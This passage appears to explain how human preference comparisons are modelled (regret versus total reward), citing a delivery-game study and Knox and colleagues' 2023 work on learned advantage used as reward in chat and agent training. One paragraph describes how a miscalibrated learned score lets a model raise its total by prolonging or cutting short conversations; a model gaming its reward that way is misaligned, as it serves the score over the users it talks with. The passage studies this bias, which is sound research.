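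To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game with rewards in dollars, then asked them to compare short clips of play. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted the comparisons better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (guessing gives 0.69). The experiment shows that people consider where a clip leaves the player, but not whether they ignore good and bad luck, because chance doesn't affect the result of a move in this game.

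The two models give the same predictions when both sequences start in the same state, run to the end, and involve no chance in the transitions. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions, so the distinction makes no difference for them.

A response in a conversation is only one turn, so it matters whether annotators judge it by its immediate value alone or also by what it leads to. Suppose a request is ambiguous. Guessing what the user meant is worth 1 on average and ends the conversation, while asking a question is worth 0 now but leads to an answer worth 2. Annotators who consider only immediate value will prefer the guess, and those who also consider later turns will prefer the question.

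Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, note that developers of chat models usually maximise each turn's score without considering later turns. This is hard to justify if the scores measure only the value so far. But if annotators judge decisions, the learned score approximates the optimal advantage, which is the value of a response minus that of the best available one, counting later turns in both. Choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn is then correct.

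Adding such scores over several turns can bias a model toward longer or shorter conversations. True advantages avoid this because the best response always has an advantage of exactly 0, but comparisons don't fix the zero point of a learned score. If the best response at every turn scores +1, the model can raise its total by prolonging the conversation, and if it scores −1, by ending it early. Knox and colleagues tested this kind of bias in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. Using the learned advantage as a reward changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs, 73 of them in the direction they had predicted.

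When agents use tools, their results depend partly on luck. If a sensible search fails because a website is down, an annotator could reasonably mark the attempt down for its result or approve of the decision to search. To use the scores correctly, a developer has to tell annotators whether to judge the result or the decision.
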